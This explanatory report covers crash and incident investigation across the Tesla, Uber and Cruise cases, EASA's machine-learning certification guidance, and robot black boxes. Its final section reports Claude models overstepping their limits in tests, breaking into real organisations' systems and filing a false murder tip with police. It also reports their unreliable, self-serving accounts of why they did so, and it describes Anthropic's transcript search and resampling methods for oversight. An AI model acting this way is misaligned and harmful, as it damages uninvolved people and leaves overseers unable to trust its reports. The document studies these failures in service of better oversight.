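In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on McGee, who was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for his phone. It said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that carmakers will hold back safety features if juries punish them when drivers misuse those features. Tesla's argument has some merit, because a driver in an ordinary car can also drop a phone and miss a stop sign, and the plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have done so without Autopilot.

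The plaintiffs also challenged design choices that Tesla made long before the crash. When the trial opened, Fortune (2025) reported their argument that Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot so that it worked only on the large roads it was designed for. Tesla warned drivers in its manual to use Autosteer, the steering feature, only on highways and limited-access roads, yet McGee could still use it on a two-lane rural road. The plaintiffs also said that Autopilot did too little to monitor drivers' attention. They could make both arguments without the snapshot, which was mainly relevant to whether the car should have warned McGee or braked.

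Tesla's complaint about the data dispute is stronger. Judge Bloom had found no deliberate concealment, and during the trial she ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. The motion quotes Cummings telling the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Cummings was not in the jury room, so this is a guess. If she is right, losing the data added more to the damages against Tesla than the data's contents did.

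Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, and Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also supported the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief for Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

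Tesla could win a large reduction without winning the whole appeal. It argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages. If the court agrees, the cap would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

The investigation of an earlier death went much more smoothly. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Uber gave it comprehensive data from the trip and a playback of the sensor recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this timeline.

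| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
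| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer round |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The human operator takes the wheel |

The car kept going because of a design rule that the classifications alone would not have revealed. Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an object newly classified as "other" as stationary. As its classification of the woman changed, the software kept discarding the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road.

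When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule made it delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision, even though a slower impact might have been less deadly.

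Logs this detailed let an engineer estimate what a better design would have achieved. The recorded speeds suggest the car was about 160 feet away 2.6 seconds before impact. Braking within Uber's limits, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet. So the car could probably have avoided hitting her if the software had correctly predicted her path even that late.

The NTSB could say how a change of classification affected the prediction, but its timeline doesn't show why the software first classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Finding out why would require looking inside the model, but this was hardly necessary for fixing the car. Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history after a change of classification, and so that it brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid a crash.

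The NTSB's role probably made it easier for Uber to cooperate. The agency investigates to prevent future accidents, not to assign legal blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, but it also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome fits Elish's concept of a "moral crumple zone" well, although the operator was in fact looking away from the road.

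An independent investigator can also clear a carmaker's software, and its finding is more convincing than the carmaker's own would be. After a Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

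### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had good data on its worst crash but failed to tell regulators what the data showed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, the car then tried to pull over when it should have stayed still, and dragged her about 20 feet.

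Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when they met regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the employees had intended to play the full video and let regulators see the dragging for themselves. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

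Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports that it had to file with NHTSA. Since June 2021, a standing general order from the agency has required companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers driverless cars and driver assistance such as Autopilot, though for driver assistance it mostly applies to serious crashes. The 30-second rule is sensible because without it, a company could leave out a crash like McGee's on the grounds that Autopilot had aborted 1.65 seconds before impact.

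| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

In its agreement with the Department of Justice, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines total about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits harmed the company much more. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The crash itself, competition and cost all contributed to that decision, so it can't be attributed to the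 incomplete reports alone.

The reporting order helps NHTSA spot groups of similar crashes to investigate. But the companies write the reports, which are only summaries. NHTSA can demand the underlying video and logs, but after a report like Cruise's, its staff would first need some reason to suspect that anything was missing. Crash counts are also hard to compare, because a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. A company may therefore report more crashes because it detects more of them, even if its cars drive no worse. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days to report a serious crash instead of one.

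## Traceability and explanation requirements for machine learning in aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers have much less freedom than carmakers, who largely decide what their cars record. This is because a regulator must certify aircraft equipment before anyone can fly with it, and the manufacturer has to show how it designed and tested the software. Europe's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021.

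The second version of EASA's concept paper, on Level 1 and 2 machine learning applications (2024), makes traceability, explanation and recording parts of one argument that a system is safe. Level 1 systems assist a pilot or air traffic controller, who makes every decision and carries it out. Level 2 systems can also choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees them and can override them at any time.

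### From requirement to code and back

Aviation engineers use the word traceability more strictly than most people in AI do. Each requirement must be linked to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. DO-178C, the software standard that European and American regulators accept, requires these links for all but the least critical software.

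Suppose an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Programmers turn this into a more detailed requirement, then into a line of code that compares the height with 500 and checks a sensor on the wheels. Testers check that, with the wheels up, the alarm sounds at 499 feet but not at 501. If somebody later wants to change 500 to 400, the links between the requirements, code and tests show which code to edit and which tests to repeat.

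Tracing backwards catches code that shouldn't be there. Engineers measure which lines ran during the tests. If a line never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the line may serve no purpose. This check should reveal a leftover command that could silence the alarm in flight.

However, tracing can't show that a requirement was right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did broadly what Boeing had specified. Boeing had mistakenly relied on a single sensor and assumed that pilots would respond quickly, and perfect links between requirements and code would not have revealed either mistake.

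### Why a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions. A typical unit calculates:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are inputs, such as the brightness of pixels, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Each weight affects the output for many images. A network may have to find runways in the rain, but no engineer chose a weight to handle rain, and nobody can point to one the way a programmer can point to the number 500.

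The program that runs the network is easy to trace, but tracing it achieves little. It might have a few hundred lines that repeat the same arithmetic, and a single photograph can make nearly all of them run. The share of lines tested would therefore be close to 100% after one test, before anyone knew whether the network could recognise a runway at dusk.

Bas Gouverneur heads Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera systems for aircraft. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, a magazine article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, Gouverneur says that training adjusts millions of parameters, too many for a person to trace their effects on the output. EASA (2026) made the same point more cautiously in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. Engineers can still state a requirement and test whether the system meets it, but they lose the step in between, where a reviewer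 would normally check that the design meets the requirement for the right reason.

### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement for the missing links is learning assurance, a set of planned steps meant to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The evidence must also show that the network performs well on new data and copes with all foreseeable conditions. Because nobody can inspect the weights for mistakes, the traces run through the data instead:

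1. Engineers describe the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then the conditions that the part containing the network must handle.
2. They turn those conditions into requirements for the data.
3. They collect and label the data, check it against the requirements, and keep some of it apart for testing.
4. They train the network and record the settings.
5. They verify the trained network on data that it has not seen.
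6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, then verify it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.
7. They test the finished system against the original requirements.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W, because engineers have to verify the data and the training before they build the version that runs on the aircraft.

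The early steps are the hardest to specify. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without prescribing tools or methods, and gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a network. If someone forgets an operating condition in the first step, it will probably be missing from the training data and the tests too, and the mistake would pass every later check, as the sensor requirement at Boeing did.

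### A camera that looks for runways

EASA and Daedalean developed much of this process together. Their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), used a landing aid as its example. A camera on the aircraft photographs the view ahead. A neural network estimates the probability that the picture contains a runway and marks the runway's four corners. Conventional software then combines the results from successive pictures to guide the pilot.

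An invented set of records for such a system shows how the traces work.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Operating condition | Daytime landings on runways with snow along the edges |
| Data requirement | At least 60 approaches to 20 such runways, filmed from 3 nautical miles out to half a mile |
| Dataset | 64 approaches to 21 runways, with the date, the camera and the person who marked the corners |
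| Training | Version 12, trained on 45 approaches to 15 of the runways |
| Verification | Version 12 found the runway on all 19 approaches to the other six |

Suppose a pilot reports that the system stopped detecting a snowy runway late one afternoon. An engineer traces the records and finds that all 64 approaches in the data took place before noon. The data met the requirement, but the requirement did not cover low sun reflecting off snow. The company now knows what data to collect, and the regulator can ask who approved the requirement.

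But this trace is less specific than the one for the wheels alarm. It links the network to the evidence for it, not to a mechanism, so the engineer still can't say which weights made it miss the runway. The repair also requires more testing. A programmer can correct one line of code and repeat a few tests, but retraining can change every weight, so the company has to recheck the old conditions along with the new one.

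The amount of data can also be misleading. At 100 knots, each approach in the table lasts 90 seconds, and a camera taking ten pictures a second would produce 17,100 test pictures from 19 approaches. Most would be nearly identical to the picture before. If the approaches were independent and the system succeeded on all of them, the highest failure rate p still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

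(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05

This gives p of about 15%, or roughly one failed approach in seven. For larger numbers of approaches, p is close to 3 divided by that number, so a company would need about 300,000 approaches without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 100,000.

Combining consecutive pictures helps, but glare that hides the runway in one picture will probably hide it in the next. Three misses in a row are thus more likely than if the network missed the runway at random in 1% of pictures, when they would happen about once in a million. *CoDANN II*, the second report by Daedalean and EASA, therefore covers ways to detect pictures unlike the training data, estimate the network's uncertainty, and combine the network with conventional tracking software. Its detailed example is a system that spots other aircraft.

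EASA limits the consequences of this uncertainty by restricting where companies can use machine learning. Aviation software levels run from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. For now, EASA will not accept networks trained on labelled data at level A or B, and it accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. Manufacturers can normally meet level B with two independently developed items that each meet level C, but EASA does not allow this for items in the machine-learning part of a system.

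### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Timing matters because even a correct explanation does not help the pilot fly the aircraft unless it arrives during the flight.

EASA's "development and post-operational explainability" is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want to connect inputs with outputs, find biases and learn where the network performs badly. For the runway camera, an engineer might map the pixels that most influenced the result and find that the network had relied more on the approach lights than on the runway.

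Operational explainability is for pilots and controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and decide whether to rely on it. A pilot using the landing aid might see an outline around the runway, or a warning that glare is making the result unreliable, rather than a pixel map, which would be distracting at 500 feet.

The division is sensible, but it groups investigators with developers, who have much easier access to the system. A developer has the network, the training data and the software for examining them. An investigator may have to ask the developer for all three, much as the NTSB had to ask Uber for its playback of the Arizona crash. Detailed explanations for investigators will therefore depend as much on access as on technique.

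EASA also acknowledges that engineers "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'". When they can't, its guidance requires them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. For example, the landing aid could compare the camera's result with the runway's position on a map and warn the pilot if the two disagree, even if nobody can explain why.

### What the aircraft should record

The concept paper calls for data to be recorded for two purposes, monitoring a system's safety in ordinary use and helping investigate incidents and accidents. Investigation is easier with Daedalean's networks than with the bank's language model, because the networks' weights are fixed before flight. According to Gouverneur, the same input always produces the same output. An investigator with the right version of the network and the original picture could rerun it and reproduce its exact output.

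The difficulty is storing the pictures. If each is 512 by 512 pixels with three bytes per pixel, ten pictures a second take up about 7.9 megabytes before compression. A modern flight data recorder typically stores about 1.5 kilobytes a second, roughly 5,000 times less. The network's own output, eight coordinates and a probability, would take up only about 360 bytes a second.

One compromise is to store the output continuously and the pictures only around unusual events. Something other than the network would have to trigger the picture recording, because a network that misses a runway doesn't detect that anything unusual has happened. The trigger could be the pilot abandoning the landing, or the map showing a runway where the network detected none.

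The recorder should also store what the pilot saw. In the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, the recorder had not kept the position of the guidance bars on the pilots' displays, so investigators had to work out which manoeuvres the bars might have indicated. An AI system that gives explanations in flight creates the same problem, because its explanation may contribute to the pilot's mistake.

### How much of the guidance has reached a certified product

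Companies have had to use EASA's guidance in real projects since April 2022. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) required applicants with a neural network to show that they met the applicable objectives of the first concept paper, because the existing rules for small aircraft had no adequate standards for explainability or ethics.

The leading test case is PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, gliders and drones, using a neural network supplied by Daedalean. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for certification in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system at the same time. The aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported in June that the companies were seeking approval at level C and expected it by the end of that year.

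In October 2025, AOPA wrote that no regulator had certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and the third had been due to begin that summer. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and final approval, in that order, so the regulators had not finished judging the most novel evidence, which concerns whether a trained network works well enough. EASA's September 2026 conference paper still describes AI assistance for pilots as something the industry is exploring, and its list of achievements includes guidance, research and proposed rules but no certified product.

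The worked examples in the 2024 concept paper are also weaker evidence than a certified product would be. EASA says it applied its guidelines to them only partially. Learning assurance is a careful and plausible method, but it has no record of safe airline flights to show that it works.

The guidance is not yet law either. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the section of the EU's AI Act that includes the logging duty, so aviation rules will probably impose a version of that duty on aircraft makers. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general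 rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's slides (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) show this phase of work running until 2027.

The proposed third version of EASA's concept paper, open for comments until August, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, which need less supervision and where the human may be at a distance or absent (EASA, 2026). The 2024 paper warned that giving authority to a system at this level would affect who is accountable, but treated accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged.

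That view of Level 2 is too optimistic, because a pilot who has two seconds to notice and override an automatic action is formally accountable but may have no real chance to prevent an accident. The 2026 conference paper handles this better. It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that authorities should ask whether the expected role is realistic.

### Why flight recorders work

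Air France 447 illustrates what a flight recorder adds to other records. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In its last minutes it automatically sent 24 maintenance messages, some of which pointed to inconsistent airspeed readings. Within about three months, EASA ordered airlines to replace a type of speed sensor. But the messages could not show how the crew responded.

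Searchers recovered the recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres almost two years later. The data showed that the autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft fell for about three and a half minutes. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude and in recovering from a stall, and European rules later made stall recovery training compulsory.

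Several conditions made this possible. International rules require airliners to carry recorders, so the airline could not choose to fly without one. The recorder's memory sits in a case built to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. A state agency read the data, and the manufacturer contributed expertise but did not control the inquiry. As with the NTSB's investigations, international rules kept the inquiry separate from questions of blame. Regulators could also order repairs or ground the aircraft.

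Airlines also routinely download recordings from ordinary flights and look for warning signs, such as approaches that are too fast.

Nobody has measured how much of aviation's improvement came from recorders alone, because better engines, simulators and collision warnings arrived over the same decades. Recorder coverage also has gaps. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, nobody switched off the cockpit voice recorder before its two-hour loop recorded over the event. American law now requires recorders that hold 25 hours. Most light private aircraft, the kind PilotEye is meant for, don't have to carry a flight recorder.

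AI systems outside aviation usually lack most of these conditions.

| Condition | Airliners | AI systems elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory recording | Required by international rules | The EU's duty for high-risk AI starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Protected storage | A crash-proof case on the aircraft | Often the company's own servers, where its staff can delete the data |
| Independent investigation | A state agency after every serious accident | The NTSB for some car crashes, but rarely anyone for other uses |
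| Separation from blame | Built into the inquiry's purpose | The facts often emerge through lawsuits or the company's own review |
| Power to order repairs | Regulators can ground an aircraft type | Depends on the product and the country |

Independent investigation is probably the most important of these aviation practices to copy. Better data storage in the car would not have helped after the Florida crash if the police still had to ask Tesla to read the data. Independent investigation would also be expensive. Airliners rarely crash, so an agency can spend a year or more on each case, but no agency could do that for every disputed decision about a loan or a benefit. It would have to choose the cases that were most serious or most likely to recur.

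### A black box for robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed a similar recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). It would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal state. They argued that investigators need this record to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that it is therefore essential to establishing who was responsible.

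*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with an invented case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home, with her care robot wandering about nearby. The robot should have called for help but did not. A recorder could help investigators work out whether the sensors missed the fall, the software classified her as asleep, or the robot tried to call when the internet connection was down. Each problem would need a different repair, and only the last might have nothing to do with the manufacturer.

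*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes an open standard for recording a social robot's sensor and motor data and its control decisions. It was a first draft for discussion, so manufacturers did not have to follow it. A common format would still be valuable, because investigators could read the data without relying on software from the company under investigation.

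To test the approach, Winfield and colleagues planned to stage accidents with real robots, using volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' conclusions. They could learn more by giving the recorder's data to only half the investigating teams and comparing how many in each half found the true cause. However, a staged accident can't test whether a manufacturer would hand over damaging data after a real one, and that was the main difficulty in the Tesla case.

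## Reconstructing what AI agents did from their transcripts

The laboratories that build AI agents already keep transcripts, the stored records of agents' runs, which are similar to the black box that Winfield and Jirotka want for robots. In 2026 Anthropic used transcripts to investigate how its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems and sent a false murder tip to the police. These investigations are unusually good evidence of what transcripts can explain, because Anthropic published detailed figures and withdrew part of its first explanation.

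### What a transcript contains

After receiving an instruction, an agent writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), makes a tool call, such as running a command or opening a web page, and gets a result. It repeats these steps until it finishes or runs out of time. A transcript stores all of this in order. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic numbers the reasoning by the action that follows it, so a reader can look up what a model wrote just before action 81.

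One of the transcripts in that assessment records 1,881 actions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software periodically condenses the earlier text in such a long session. An investigator therefore needs to know which text the model could see at each step. Anthropic paused this run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Late in the session, the model almost never acknowledged that they might, but it did so in about 40% of its answers right after the software condensed the text.

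### Searching 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent searched these runs and found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

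The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

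A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read 9.2 million, so in practice software has to read them. But nobody knows how many incidents the software missed. It found all four known incidents, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a search that catches only about half of all incidents. The test was also easy, since Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

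### What the models had done

All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The same outside partner built all the exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The table summarises Anthropic's account.

| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
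|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name | Simulated, until it recognised the name |
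| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Part of the exercise |

Sometimes the list of actions is enough to find a cause. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it couldn't complete the task. It then tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so failed because of a bug in Anthropic's test software. An engineer can see this in the transcript and fix the command without a theory of the model's goals.

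Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, according to CyberScoop. Those two might not have found out if Anthropic had never searched its transcripts.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

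The instructions had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Transcripts are useful for finding this kind of explanation because a reader can compare the instructions with what the model did. According to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum that summarised Anthropic's report, Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures it described. Still, most people would know without being told that they should not invent evidence in a murder case.

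Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding it, as CBS News reports, and published its report two days later. The police said their system had flagged the tip as spam and nobody had passed it on for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and the headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

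The recording had worked perfectly. What was missing was anyone reading the record, and the same was true of the break-ins.

| Case | When it happened | When someone noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by the early Opus 4.6 | January | August | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April | Late July | Anthropic searched after OpenAI's disclosure |
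| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic found it in test logs |
| UK government test | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | A security team saw unusual data transfers |

The UK case involved the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two exercises, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs.

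AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed data leaving the research systems on 28 July, so detection took at most about three days. The team was monitoring network traffic, which is much quicker than reading transcripts and does not depend on what the agent writes about itself. Anthropic could have caught the tip that night with a similar alarm that alerted a person whenever a test submitted a form to a government website, much as the hospital in the email experiment caught its staff within hours.

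The nine days between finding the tip and telling the police are harder to excuse. Anthropic was preparing a report on several cases and may have wanted to check them all first. But the police needed only one transcript to discard the tip, and Anthropic already had it.

### What Anthropic and the regulators did next

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, also covers models that ran commands on outside servers, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or token, and evaded limits on their web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

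Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it makes the other cases much harder for the public to check than the Philadelphia case, where the police commented publicly.

Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training and some cybersecurity tests earlier in the summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated review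 of recent transcripts and live monitoring that alerts a person. These changes address the gap between recording transcripts and reading them.

METR's investigation should be the most useful check on Anthropic's account. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. But Anthropic chose the investigator and agreed to the terms, so METR is less independent of Anthropic than the NTSB is of a carmaker.

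The European Commission, a more independent authority, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test that reached the internet by mistake counts as real-world testing. The exemption is meant for laboratory experiments, so it seems a poor fit for a test in which a model broke into somebody else's database.

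### How Anthropic tried to work out why

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures. It said Claude had attacked real targets, apparently because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that Claude kept writing this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

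By then its researchers had used four methods. They read the reasoning. They cut transcripts off at chosen points and asked the model questions, as if someone had interrupted the test. They used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. And they ran experiments called resampling, which work like this:

1. Take the transcript up to a chosen action.
2. Change one thing, such as the evidence that a target is real.
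3. Let the model continue from there many times.
4. Count how often it still takes the harmful action.

The bank needed this test for its mortgage assistant, and Anthropic could run it properly because it had the exact models. If a stated reason caused an action, changing that reason should change the action, so nobody has to trust the model's explanation of its own actions.

The researchers found little support for Mythos 5's stated reason. When they showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system, the copies said yes for 79% of the results. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Just before action 81, it noted that a website's protections looked like those of the real internet, but before the next action it decided that it was probably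 in a simulation.

The resampling results are more telling.

| Change to the Mythos 5 transcript | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that the target was real, just before it committed to its plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time |
| A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
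| A reminder of which systems it could touch, immediately before the action | It stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company suspected that momentum played a part, because a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to override a clear instruction. This explanation is better than the one from July, though the July explanation was not entirely wrong. A model that writes "this might be real" may still treat a simulation as more likely, and Mythos 5 did abandon its original route once the evidence was conclusive.

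The model's answers to questions were also unreliable. It admitted possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally and in 27% when told that the operators would not read the answer. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. When the researchers challenged such admissions across more cases, the model went back to claiming certainty in 56% of them and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

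Opus 4.7's stated reason matched its behavior much better. It had written that the company was real but belonged to the exercise. When the researchers added a record showing that the company was a long-established business, the model still engaged with the site in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So the model's assumption that it had permission seems to have affected what it did, as its reasoning implied. This doesn't show that the assumption was justified, and when the researchers asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

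Each transcript also records only a single run, so it can't show how reliably a model behaves. The internal research model's transcript accurately recorded that it stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Someone who read only the transcript might wrongly conclude that the model could be trusted to stop, when the good outcome was mostly luck.

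The tools for reading internal activity added little. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool found signs that the model internally represented them as real. Anthropic warns that this tool can make things up and treats the result as inconclusive. The other results also have a weakness, because language models did much of the grading and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons, such as the one between runs with and without the reminder, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both sides.

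### From the transcript to a choice made in training

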